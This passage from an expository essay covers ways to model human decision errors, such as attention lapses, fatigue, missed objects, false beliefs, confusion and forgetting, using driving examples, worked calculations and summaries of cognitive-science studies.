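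| State-dependent error level, with c = 5 in this position | 1.7% |
| Personal habits | 50% |

The last row starts from the same average as the first and assumes habits as strong as those in the earlier example of personal error rates at merges. Stronger or weaker habits would change the figure. But a few hundred repeat visits would be enough to distinguish a 50% chance from a 2% one, and a researcher would only have to count how often players repeat exactly the same blunder.

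## How can attention and fatigue be represented?

A driver can meet the same gap in the same traffic on two mornings, but watch it closely on the first and be thinking about work on the second. The state s is identical both times, so a model in which β depends only on s predicts the same error rate. As with the aborted overtake, the modeler can add a variable m to the state, so that the error level depends on (s, m), and infer m from behavior or sensors. Here m is an internal variable that describes the driver's mind or body instead of her maneuver.

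Attention does seem to vary in this way. In *Sharing the spotlight* (Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), 11 people, two monkeys and three mice moved through a virtual meadow toward one of two leaf shapes. Their speed and accuracy changed in stretches that could last several tens of trials, and features of the task did not predict these changes. The method favors this result somewhat, because the researchers averaged each measure over five trials to reduce the influence of individual trials, and averaging also makes neighboring trials look alike.

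### Few values and fixed dynamics

Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, give a general form for such models. Adapted to a driver, it reads

mₜ ~ f(mₜ₋₁, everything observed so far) and aₜ ~ g(sₜ, mₜ),

where f and g are probability distributions. The first describes how the internal variable changes, and the second how the driver acts.

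This form excludes almost nothing. If m can record the driver's whole past, every possible past can have its own error level, so any error that depends on history counts as "state-dependent". A modeler could even label the driver inattentive at exactly the moments when she made mistakes. No behavior could then contradict the claim that error depends on the state.

The claim is testable only if m has few values and changes by fixed rules, which the modeler can fit to some trips and check against others. The rules must also let m change while s stays the same. Kim and colleagues let planning depth depend only on the current state, so their model can represent a driver who plans less in heavy traffic, but not one whose mind wanders at random on an empty road.

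### Engaged or lapsed

In the simplest useful version, m has two values, engaged and lapsed. An engaged driver errs in 2% of decisions, while a lapsed driver chooses at random and so errs in 50%. From one decision to the next, an engaged driver stays engaged with probability 0.95, and a lapsed driver stays lapsed with probability 0.80. A lapse therefore lasts five decisions on average.

In the long run, she spends 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of her time in the lapsed state, so her overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%.

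Now suppose the observer sees one error. Lapses account for 10 of the 11.6 percentage points, so the probability that she was lapsed is 10 / 11.6 = 86%. She may have recovered since, or lapsed again if she was engaged, so the probability that she is lapsed at her next decision is

0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 70%.

The forecast for her next error is then 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 2% = 35%. Repeating these steps after every decision gives the middle column below. The last column assumes lasting personal error rates with the same average, as in the earlier example of drivers at merges.

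| What the observer has seen | Independent noise | Lapses | Personal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| One error | 11.6% | 35% | 56% |
| Three errors | 11.6% | 40% | 78% |
| One error, then three correct decisions | 11.6% | 10% | 22% |
| One error, then ten decisions that nobody observed | 11.6% | 13% | 56% |

The last row is the easiest way to tell lapses from habits. Without new observations, the effect of an error on the forecast shrinks by a quarter with each decision, because the two chances of switching, 0.05 and 0.20, add up to 0.25. If they added up to 1, the effect would vanish immediately and the errors would be independent. The forecast also cannot exceed about 40%, since even a driver who was certainly lapsed has one chance in five of recovering before her next decision, so a driver who errs at nine merges in ten would contradict this model.

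With a value gap of 2, the two error rates correspond to β = 1.95 when she is engaged and β = 0 when she is lapsed. An observer who fits one β to her whole record gets about 1, which is too low when she is engaged and too high when she is lapsed. Her attention also affects what an observer can infer about what she wants. In the earlier example of careful and hurried drivers, a cut-in multiplies by 49 the odds that the driver is hurried if she is engaged, but leaves them unchanged if she is lapsed.

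A driver's choices alone usually reveal a lapse in attention only after a mistake, which is late for an assistant to help. A camera could provide earlier evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers look away from the road before 60% of decisions when their attention has lapsed and before 10% when they are engaged. If the camera records a driver looking away, the probability that her attention has lapsed rises from 20% to 60%, and the predicted probability of a mistake in her next decision rises from 11.6% to 31%.

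A person's gaze can reveal more than whether she is paying attention. *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making* (2026) uses eye fixations to divide a decision into hidden phases. Participants watched obstacles appear in a drone's path and chose which side the drone should take. They could keep looking at the obstacles after answering, so a long look was not necessarily part of the decision.

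Pan and colleagues infer the internal variable from choices with a neural network, which they train on up to 9,000 simulated participants. The network uses both earlier and later choices. This suits a researcher analyzing a finished experiment, but an assistant deciding whether to warn a driver doesn't have the later choices yet.

### Lapses in human data

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, added engaged and random modes to existing models of four experiments. The comparison models had a constant chance of a random choice. Allowing lapses into the random mode significantly improved the fit for mice searching for rewards and for a card-gambling task, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. It did not significantly improve the fit for a learning and memory task or for a task that required planning two steps ahead.

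The median improvement in fit was only 0.16% to 1.21%, depending on the experiment, though the fit improved much more for a few individuals. One participant's accuracy dropped to chance around trial 350, which a constant noise level cannot represent. In the gambling and planning tasks, the fitted β also rose once the model accounted for lapses, as we would expect if stretches of random choices had been lowering it.

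Response times provide a partly independent check, because the model did not use them. In both experiments with published response times, people the model classed as less engaged tended to answer unusually quickly or slowly. Li and colleagues suggest boredom and outside distractions as possible reasons.

An earlier version of this work, *A generalized method for dynamic noise inference in modeling sequential decision-making*, estimates that people in the learning and memory task were engaged 91% of the time. When lapses are this rare, the modeler sees few recoveries and cannot estimate well how long a lapse lasts.

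*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) studied 153 people with depression and 31 without. On each of 100 trials, participants judged whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. The model combined engaged and lapsed modes with a drift-diffusion model, so it used both choices and response times.

People with depression were right in 78% of the decisions that the model classed as engaged and 52% of those it classed as lapsed, compared with 81% and 46% for the others. Lapsed decisions were also much faster. But the estimated chances of switching imply that people with depression would be lapsed only about 7% of the time in the long run, which would account for about one in seven of their mistakes. The rest would happen while they were engaged, probably because the mouths differed so little.

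Bian, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks*, fitted a similar model to 183 people from the same study, using a second task as well. For the face task, the two analyses agree about how often people stay engaged, but not about how quickly they recover:

| Analysis | Group | Stays engaged | Recovers from a lapse by the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
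| 2025 | With depression | 99.2% | 11% |
| 2025 | Without depression | 99.2% | 21% |
| 2026 | With depression | 99.0% | 59% |
| 2026 | Without depression | 99.7% | 99.9% |

For people with depression, the average lapse would last nine trials according to the first analysis and fewer than two according to the second. The uncertainty reported in 2025 was already large enough to allow such a gap. For people without depression, the 95% interval for the chance of recovery ran from about 0.04% to 99.4%. The differences between the groups in 2025 were also not statistically significant. An assistant would need a better estimate, because a warning is useful during a long lapse but would often arrive after a short one had ended.

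The second task also raises doubts about treating lapses as random choice. Participants had to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. The model assumed that unfocused people still respond to the surrounding arrows but are much less able to concentrate on the middle one. In decisions that the model classed as unfocused, people with depression were right only 19.5% of the time, far below chance. This result is partly circular, because the model uses mistakes to identify unfocused decisions. Still, an inattentive driver may plausibly follow the car in front instead of choosing at random, which would bias her errors toward what that car does.

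The engaged–lapsed model separates how well a person performs when she is trying from how often she is trying. *Attentional switching in larval zebrafish* (2025) calls these competence and focus, and finds that environmental factors affected the fish's competence while genetic factors affected their focus. Two drivers with the same error rate can need different help, one with judging gaps and the other with staying alert.

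### What the driver did not look at

A fully engaged driver can still miss a motorcycle in the next lane. If she plans as though the lane were empty, cutting in seems clearly right to her, and she does it confidently. A low β would misdescribe her error, because the error is biased toward cutting in and can recur every time a motorcycle is there.

Psychologists have good evidence that attention shifts choices. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (2026) reviews experiments in which steering people's gaze toward one option, for example with spatial cues, made them more likely to choose it. A correlation between gaze and choice would not show which causes which, because people also tend to look at whatever they are about to choose.

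Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model attention as a choice of which objects to include in a plan. A set of objects C produces the policy

P(a | s, C) = π*(a | s[C]),

where s[C] is the state with everything outside C removed, and π* is the best policy for that simplified state. The driver selects C at the start of an episode with probability

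P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − |C| + H(s, C)).

Here V(s, C) is the value she would actually get by following the simplified plan, |C| is the number of objects she has to keep in mind, and H(s, C) is her bias toward or against certain kinds of objects. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

Suppose the driver gains 3 points on average by including the motorcycle in her plan and loses 1 point for the attention this takes. Without a bias, she includes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. With a bias of −4 against motorcycles, the probability falls to 12%. If leaving it out would lose her 20 points instead of 3, she would almost certainly include it despite the bias.

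The same effect appeared when Banerjee and colleagues tried to recover biases from behavior. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, giving each driver a different set of biases. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately, because parked cars were so dangerous that most drivers paid attention to them whatever their biases. The most harmful biases may therefore be the hardest to infer from behavior.

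In a simulated test of whether an observer could explain inattention as a preference, a driver who tended to ignore ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. The observer tried to reproduce this behavior with inverse reinforcement learning, adjusting β, the rate of random choices, the discount on later rewards and a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting model was noisier than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and drove over the first patch but largely avoided the second. In this case, neither noise nor a preference for ice could replace a model of what the driver had ignored.

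For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases about how other vehicles move, and recovered each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. In a scene with 15 vehicles, a driver could notice any of 32,768 different sets of vehicles, so the researchers let each driver notice only one vehicle at a time. This keeps the number of possible values for m small, but real drivers usually watch more than one car.

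They estimated biases only for simulated drivers, and the observer knew the true rewards. The drivers also kept the same set of objects in mind for a whole episode, so none could notice the motorcycle halfway through a merge. These experiments show that the method can recover biases when its assumptions hold, but not that people choose what to notice in this way.

An assistant benefits from distinguishing the two kinds of inattention. Almost any sound might bring a lapsed driver back to the road, but the driver who missed the motorcycle is already paying attention and needs to know where it is. (If she does not know that motorcycles may use that lane, the problem is missing knowledge instead.)

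### The cost of responding to the state

Paying attention to the state takes effort. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) give the example of a doctor who prescribes what works reasonably well for most patients instead of tailoring each treatment. They measure the effort by the *mutual information* between states and actions, which is how much can be learned about the state from a person's action. A driver who waits at every merge has a mutual information of zero, because she waits regardless of the size of the gap.

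If people trade reward against this cost, the best policy is

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) × exp(β Q(s, a)),

where P(a) is how often the person takes action a across all states. This is a softmax with an added pull toward her usual action.

Suppose four merges in five have a small gap, where the driver should wait, and the rest have a large gap, where she should go. Either mistake loses 2 points, and β = 1. A plain softmax gives an error rate of 12% for both kinds of gap. If the model also penalizes responding to the state, she wrongly goes at only 1.6% of small gaps but wrongly waits at 53% of large ones, and her overall error rate is still 12%. An observer who fitted a state-dependent β(s) would conclude that large gaps confuse her, even though β is the same for both gaps and she makes these errors because she is used to waiting.

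Liu and colleagues tested the theory in four experiments in which people learned which key to press for each picture. They varied the pause between trials, the number of pictures and the size of the rewards. The theory predicts, for instance, that people will respond less precisely to the pictures when the pauses are short, because time spent thinking then takes away more opportunities to earn. A penalty that grows with the square of the mutual information fitted best, so each further bit of precision adds a larger penalty than the last. The researchers registered their tests of behavior in advance but chose the penalty models after seeing the data.

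### Fatigue as a slow variable

Fatigue builds up and fades gradually, so a number between 0 and 1 represents it better than two modes. Call it F. A simple model updates it every ten minutes:

- while she drives, F becomes F + a(1 − F);
- while she rests, F becomes (1 − r)F;
- at any time, β = β₀(1 − kF).

The parameter a sets how fast she tires, r how fast she recovers, and k how much fatigue lowers her rationality coefficient from its rested value, β₀. With a = 0.1, r = 0.3, k = 0.6 and β₀ = 2, all invented, her error rate at a merge with a value gap of 2 changes as follows:

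| Time | F | β | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trip | 0 | 2 | 1.8% |
| After one hour | 0.47 | 1.44 | 5.3% |
| After two hours | 0.72 | 1.14 | 9.3% |
| After a further 30 minutes of rest | 0.25 | 1.70 | 3.2% |

Human reliability analysts usually rate fatigue once for a whole task, whereas this model predicts how fatigue changes during the task. It also avoids the problem of an unrestricted m, because once the modeler has fitted the parameters, the driver's schedule determines F and nobody can adjust it to explain a mistake.

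Fatigue could instead make lapses more frequent. If the chance of lapsing rises from 5% to 10% per decision, the driver in the engaged–lapsed model is lapsed a third of the time, and her overall error rate rises from 11.6% to 18%. The two versions differ most when the stakes are high. If a mistake loses 10 points, lowering β to 1.14 gives one error in about 88,000 decisions, while a driver who is lapsed a third of the time and chooses at random during lapses errs in one decision in six.

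A third possibility is that a tired driver falls back on routine. In the small- and large-gap example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the error rate of a plain softmax to 27% at both gap sizes. In the model that penalizes responding to the state, the best policy at β = 0.5 is to wait at every merge, so fatigue would make the driver easier to predict. She would make no errors at small gaps and would err at every large one.

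The experiments on engagement provide only weak evidence about which version is right. Li and colleagues found lapses throughout their four tasks, but no strong evidence that lapses consistently became more common at any particular stage. In the 2026 analysis by Bian and colleagues, people with depression became steadily less engaged over the 100 trials of the face task, which looks like fatigue. But in the arrow task, their engagement rose slightly during the first half and then leveled off. People without depression kept about the same level of engagement throughout both tasks, although in the 2025 analysis of the face task, their engagement fell and then recovered without a break.

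Both analyses by Bian and colleagues also left out the later blocks of trials, because behavior seemed to differ between blocks. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed the part of the experiment in which people would have been most tired. In any case, making a hundred judgments about cartoon faces is less tiring than driving all night.

### Telling fatigue from learning and harder states

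Error rates over time can hide fatigue completely when learning offsets it. Suppose a learner starts with β = 1.14, and two hours of practice would raise it to 2 if she were rested. In the model above, two hours of driving multiply β by 0.57, which brings it back to 1.14. She errs at 9.3% of merges at both the start and the end, so an observer might conclude that she has neither learned nor tired. Half an hour of rest would reveal both, because her fatigue would fade while her skill remained, and her error rate would fall to 3.2%.

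Lapses may also interrupt learning. Li and colleagues, and Bian and colleagues in their 2025 model, assume that people keep learning from rewards even while they choose at random. If people learn less during a lapse, some of their later mistakes will come from what they missed. In simulations, Bian and colleagues could accurately estimate separate learning rates during and outside lapses only if they already knew when each lapse occurred.

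Fatigue can also coincide with harder states. The last merges of an evening drive may happen in less light and heavier traffic than the first, so errors would increase even if the driver stayed fresh. To separate these effects, researchers can compare the same state early and late in a session, or randomize the order of the tasks. Liu and colleagues randomized the order in their first two experiments so that no condition always came last. On real roads, drivers choose their own routes and breaks, and those who tire easily may stop early. The data for the fourth hour would then come from the most resilient drivers, making long trips look safer than they are.

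Even when the merges being compared are identical, the driver's preferences may have changed. After three hours on the road, she may care more about getting home and less about a small risk of a scrape. This would shrink the value gap, and because we can infer only the product of β and the gap from her choices, it would look exactly like a fall in β. Giving some drivers a break at random would not distinguish a change in preferences from a fall in β, because rest could restore their patience as well as their attention.

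## How can missing knowledge be represented?

Suppose a driver crosses town every morning. At one junction she can take the ring road or the road to a bridge, which would be quicker if the bridge were open. The bridge is closed until spring, but she does not know that. Each morning she reaches the barrier, assumes the repairs will be finished by tomorrow, and turns back. She is neither tired nor distracted, and she chooses well given what she believes. She makes the same error at that junction every morning until somebody tells her when the bridge will reopen.

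### Acting well in the wrong world

A model can represent this by computing the value of each action in the world the driver believes in. Let T̂(s′ | s, a) be the probability she gives to reaching state s′ if she takes action a in state s. Then

Q̂(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) × [r + max Q̂(s′, a′)] and P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q̂(s, a)),

where r is the reward for the step, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over her next actions. This is the usual softmax with her beliefs in place of the facts.

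If the bridge were open, the bridge road would be 4 points better than the ring road. As it is closed, the bridge road is 6 points worse. A driver who thinks the bridge is open with probability p therefore expects to gain 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6 points by taking it. With β = 1, this gives:

| Driver | Believed chance that the bridge is open | Takes the bridge road |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 100% | 98.2% |
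| Unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Informed | 0% | 0.2% |

Suppose half the drivers are uninformed and half are informed, and together they take the bridge road 49% of the time. A modeler who knows the true loss of 6 points and fits one β(s) to the junction gets about 0.005, which implies that drivers there choose almost at random. The fitted model predicts a 49% error rate for everybody, which is half the true rate for uninformed drivers and about 200 times the true rate for informed ones. This population has no unsure drivers, the only ones the model would suit.

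If the observer models beliefs instead, a single trip is enough to tell informed drivers from uninformed ones. Seeing someone take the bridge road multiplies by about 400 the odds that she is uninformed. Both the belief model and a policy-space model would learn to expect the same choice tomorrow, but the belief model also predicts that she will head for the bridge from any other junction where that would be quickest, and that she will stop doing so everywhere once she hears the news. Greater care would not help her, because at β = 2 an uninformed driver already takes the bridge road 99.97% of the time.

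### Ignorance or preference?

The observer may not know what the driver wants. The driver might be taking the bridge road because she likes the river. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to infer wants and beliefs together. Its simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch. The model infers how much a person values each restaurant, which ones she thinks are open, how noisy her choices are, and how steeply she discounts later rewards. The discount factor for a delay d is 1 / (1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Discounting in this way can make her give in to a temptation she had planned to resist.

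In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe in a town where a noodle shop is closed. She may be avoiding a tempting donut store, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model links what she believed about the shop to how much she likes noodles. If she thought it was open, her path makes sense only if she values noodles highly, but if she knew it was closed, her path doesn't show whether she likes them.

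Evans and his co-authors compared the model's inferences with people's. They asked 71 people to explain one of two such paths and sorted the explanations into four types. For each path, the same three types came out as most likely for the model and the participants. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Nobody knew what the imaginary walkers wanted, so these tests show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's.

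Later models apply the same idea to beliefs that change during a task. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula, which is roughly

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × Π P(action | current belief, goal),

leaving out the terms for how the world changes. The product runs over the person's actions. The paper then simplifies the problem by assuming that the person knows everything about her surroundings and the observer does not. Her actions then reveal facts about the world. Under that assumption, an observer who sees a local driver avoid the bridge road should suspect that the bridge is closed.

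### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

A person can also be wrong about what her actions do. A driver on ice, for example, may brake at a distance that would be right on a dry road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs from behavior in tasks whose rewards the observer knows, by searching for the dynamics T̂ that make the person's actions most probable.

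One task is not enough to identify what a player believes about the controls. If she always tries to reach the same target, a belief that every button leads straight there would explain anything she does. Reddy and his co-authors therefore used several targets. They also tried limiting the possible beliefs to mistakes about which button does what.

In one simulation, a user steered as though the arrow keys set her speed, when they set her acceleration, and the method recovered this belief. In another, a user on a grid had the buttons mixed up. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn her reward, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that the method had recovered. A rival method that estimated the reward and the dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, as we would expect, since error is generally hard to tell from preference.

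Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and the method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, a program worked out where each player expected her action to take the craft, then carried out the action that would actually take it there. Players then landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

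The help clearly worked, but the players may not have had a false belief. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted late would also appear to expect it to run more slowly. Reddy et al. acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding.

Their method also assumes that the belief stays fixed. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues let the belief change after each observation and trained a neural network to predict how. They fitted the network to data from 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm drifted to one side, which the participants had to discover for themselves.

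The robot could then plan its own movements to teach people faster. At first, it exaggerated its drift, which made the drift easier to notice. Ten new participants steered the robot with and without this teaching, and their commands were closer to the best ones when the robot taught them. Tian and colleagues could not observe what participants believed, so the better steering is only indirect evidence that participants' beliefs had improved. In simulations, the robot had trouble teaching learners who ignored small surprises, and it had to keep intervening.

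### Mistaking one place for another

A driver may know that the bridge is closed and still turn toward it because she confuses two similar junctions. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, model this confusion with p(ŝ | s), the probability that a person in state s thinks she is in state ŝ. If she follows a fixed set of instructions, the probability that she takes action a is the sum of p(ŝ | s) over all the states ŝ where the instructions call for a. Her errors are therefore systematic, because she does what would be right in the state she thinks she is in. Unlike the belief about the bridge, the confusion can occur on one visit and not on the next.

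In their model, a person who hesitates between states that call for different actions may also stop to check, which takes time. If both states call for the same action, she has no reason to check.

Instructions that would be best if followed without error can therefore be worse than others for someone who confuses two situations. Suppose a driver should turn left at junction A, where turning right loses her 20 minutes, and right at junction B, where turning left loses her only 1 minute. If she confuses the two junctions 10% of the time, telling her the correct turn for each loses her an average of 2 minutes at A and 0.1 at B. Telling her to turn left at both loses her nothing at A and 1 minute at B, about half as much in total.

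To test this idea, Gopalakrishnan and his co-authors first showed 16 people colored squares for half a second each and asked them to pick each color from a list. Most mistakes were between the two greens or between the two reds. People seemed more likely to mistake the darker red for the lighter one than the reverse.

Twenty other people then moved through a hidden grid in which a color marked each position, following instructions for each color. The researchers excluded one participant who seemed to be guessing. Among the rest, instructions that allowed for confusion saved an average of 1.45 points per run, where reaching the goal was worth 10 points. The model used average confusion rates from the first group, so it needed no information about the individuals it helped.

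### Forgetting

Telling the driver about the bridge helps only as long as she remembers it. In *More Than Irrational*, the simulated person sees an object at one end of a T-shaped maze and must walk to the matching object at the other. At each step, every memory of the object has a fixed probability of vanishing. The person plans as well as possible with what she still remembers.

With a decay rate of 0.4, a single memory survives three steps only 22% of the time, but at least one of five memories survives 70% of the time, so the simulated person learned to look at the object repeatedly before leaving. At a decay rate of 0.7, she tended to forget on the way and go back to check. At 1, she guessed without looking. An observer who saw only the route might attribute the extra steps to noise.

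The observer in this study tries many possible decay rates and memories, and gives more weight to those that predict the person's actions. The error in its estimate, averaged over different decay rates, fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. An assistant that used these estimates rarely interrupted people with good memories. It gave more reminders and advice to moderately forgetful people, and told those with the worst memories directly where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

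All of these people were simulated, though. The observer knew the maze and the form of the memory process, and had to find only one number. Real people forget in more complicated ways, and they can also write things down.

### Knowing the facts but not working them out

A driver may know that the bridge is closed and that her shortcut ends at the bridge, yet not put the two together in time. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent such a person by how long she searches for a good plan. If πₙ is the policy she reaches after n steps of search, her choices follow

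P(a | s) = Σ p(n) × πₙ(a | s),

where p(n) is the probability that she stops after n steps. Kim and colleagues' mixture of planning horizons has the same form, but there the weights depend on the state, while here they belong to a person or group. The calculation is fast because a single long search passes through all the shorter ones on the way.

Jacob and his co-authors object that a softmax depends only on the true value of each action, not on how hard that value is to work out. They describe someone in a maze who prefers one of two goals but goes to the other when the route to the first is hard to find. A route can become harder to find without either route changing length, so a softmax with a fixed β predicts no change in behavior. A lower β(s) in the harder maze would predict more errors. But it would make all errors that lose the same amount of value equally likely, whereas someone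 who can search only a limited amount would more often choose goals that are easy to find.

They fitted the model to mazes, a color-naming game and chess:

| Task | Whose choices? | Search-budget model | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated | 44% | 20% |
| Describing colors, grouped by players' skill | Human | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Describing colors, grouped by difficulty | Human | 82.7% | 83.5% |
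| Chess moves, grouped by rating | Human | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The figures are the share of correct predictions. The rival model is a Boltzmann model in the first three rows, and in chess it is a model that varies how players explore possible moves. The search-budget model's large advantage in mazes came from data it had generated itself. With human data, the difference was small or the rival model did better. In chess, a model with no search was right 42.1% of the time and one with a single fixed budget was right 43.6% of the time, so most of the gain came from including search at all.

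More encouragingly, the fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as we would expect if they measured thinking. This matters to an assistant because a driver who already knows that the bridge is closed needs to hear that her shortcut leads to it, and repeating that it is closed would not help her.

### How error falls as knowledge arrives

Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a simple model of learning that teachers have used since the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes its five parameters: the chance that the student knows the skill at the start, the chance of learning it between one problem and the next, the chance of forgetting it, the *slip rate* (the chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill) and the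 *guess rate* (the chance of a right answer from one who does not).

If K is the current probability that she knows the skill, S the slip rate and G the guess rate, then after a correct answer Bayes' rule changes K to

K(1 − S) / [K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G].

The model then allows for learning and forgetting before the next problem. Pradhan and colleagues give an example with K = 40%, a learning rate of 4%, a forgetting rate of 1%, a guess rate of 10% and a slip rate of 5%. One correct answer raises the predicted chance of success on the next problem from 44% to 83%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 16%. Averaged over many students, the error rate falls from 56% on the first problem to 30% on the thirtieth, even though the slip and guess rates stay the same.

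The closed bridge fits the same scheme. An informed driver errs 0.2% of the time, and an uninformed driver chooses correctly by chance 1.8% of the time. If half the drivers know at first and each of the others has a 5% chance per day of learning of the closure, the overall error rate falls from 49% to 18% in 20 days, even though β stays at 1. A modeler who fitted β(s) every week would wrongly conclude that the junction was becoming less confusing.

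In knowledge tracing, as in other models with hidden causes, different parameters can explain the same answers. When a good student gets a problem wrong, she may have slipped or forgotten the skill. Pradhan and colleagues simulated answers from 100 students using the values above, then estimated the parameters from those answers. They estimated a forgetting rate of 2.2% when the true rate was 1%, and a slip rate of 3.6% when the true rate was 5%. They also cap the slip and guess rates at 50%, which assumes that a student who knows a skill is at least as likely to answer correctly as incorrectly.

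Later versions let the slip and guess rates depend on the problem or context, much as β(s) depends on the state. Neural networks that track students, beginning with Deep Knowledge Tracing in 2015, often predict better, but their internal states are hard to interpret. According to Pradhan and colleagues, their predictive advantage shrinks on several datasets when the older model includes forgetting. But a forgetting rate that improves predictions may not measure how quickly students forget. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) finds that researchers can recover the parameters of its own learning model exactly if they design what the learner encounters, but the estimates degenerate on ordinary observational data.

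The basic model also records only whether an answer is right, so it cannot distinguish a student with no idea from one with a firm misconception, who gives the same wrong answer every time. To tell them apart, the modeler needs to represent what the student believes.

### Runs that are not independent

Most methods for fitting error models multiply the probabilities of a person's separate runs, as if each were an independent draw from the same policy. This assumption fails when the person learns between runs. Suppose a driver takes the bridge road for ten mornings, hears about the closure, and takes the ring road for the next ten. An observer who ignores the order sees ten errors in 20 independent trips and estimates her error rate at between 27% and 73%, when her actual chance of an error tomorrow is 0.2%. An observer who treats the choices as evidence of what she wants would conclude that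 she is indifferent between the two roads.

The problem also affects tests of a model. If a researcher sets aside random trips for testing, the model will have been trained on trips from the days just before and after each one, so it may appear to predict learning when it is only interpolating. Testing on the last trips, or on all the trips of some drivers, avoids this.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed a fixed policy, and examines what an observer can learn without that assumption. One kind of learner it considers makes mistakes at first, but her average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. The observer can find out what is best for her by copying her latest choice in each state. But no method can guarantee good estimates of how much she values the alternatives, because once she stops choosing them,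 she reveals nothing more about them.

The other kind of learner, whose choices follow a softmax, keeps making errors even as she learns the true values. An observer who knows β can use these errors to infer how much the alternatives are worth to her, by counting how often she takes each action. The average error of these estimates shrinks over time. Her persistent noise therefore makes her values easier to infer, provided it follows the softmax.

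### When to correct a false belief

An assistant need not correct every false belief. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent until a mistaken belief interferes with what someone is trying to do. In one example, it says nothing while a man is wrong about where an apple is, then brings him the apple from the refrigerator when he cannot find it. Likewise, an assistant need not tell a driver about the bridge if the driver has no reason to cross the river.

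False beliefs can also shape what people ask for. *BASIS* (2026) describes a programmer who sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing, and asks an AI to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. An assistant that treats the request as a reliable guide to what she wants will reinstall the package and leave the problem unsolved.

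An assistant that tracks what a person has had the chance to see can detect a false belief before it causes an error. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) does this in a household by passively monitoring a person and notifying her about relevant objects. The experiment assumed that people perceive perfectly. A driving assistant with this assumption would assume the driver had read every sign she passed, so it would not warn her about a closure if she had missed the sign for it.

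### When β(s) is good enough

A model can leave out individual beliefs when people use it only to predict an average over many people. Suppose 1,000 drivers reach the junction each morning, half of them uninformed, and the highway agency wants to know how many will have to turn back. The fitted β(s) of 0.005 correctly predicts 492.

This works only while the mix of beliefs stays the same. If 80% of drivers were uninformed, 786 would turn back, but no β(s) of 0 or more can predict more than 500. The agency also can't use the fitted β(s) to decide whether to put up a sign. The belief model predicts that if every driver reads the sign and believes it, only two or three will turn back.
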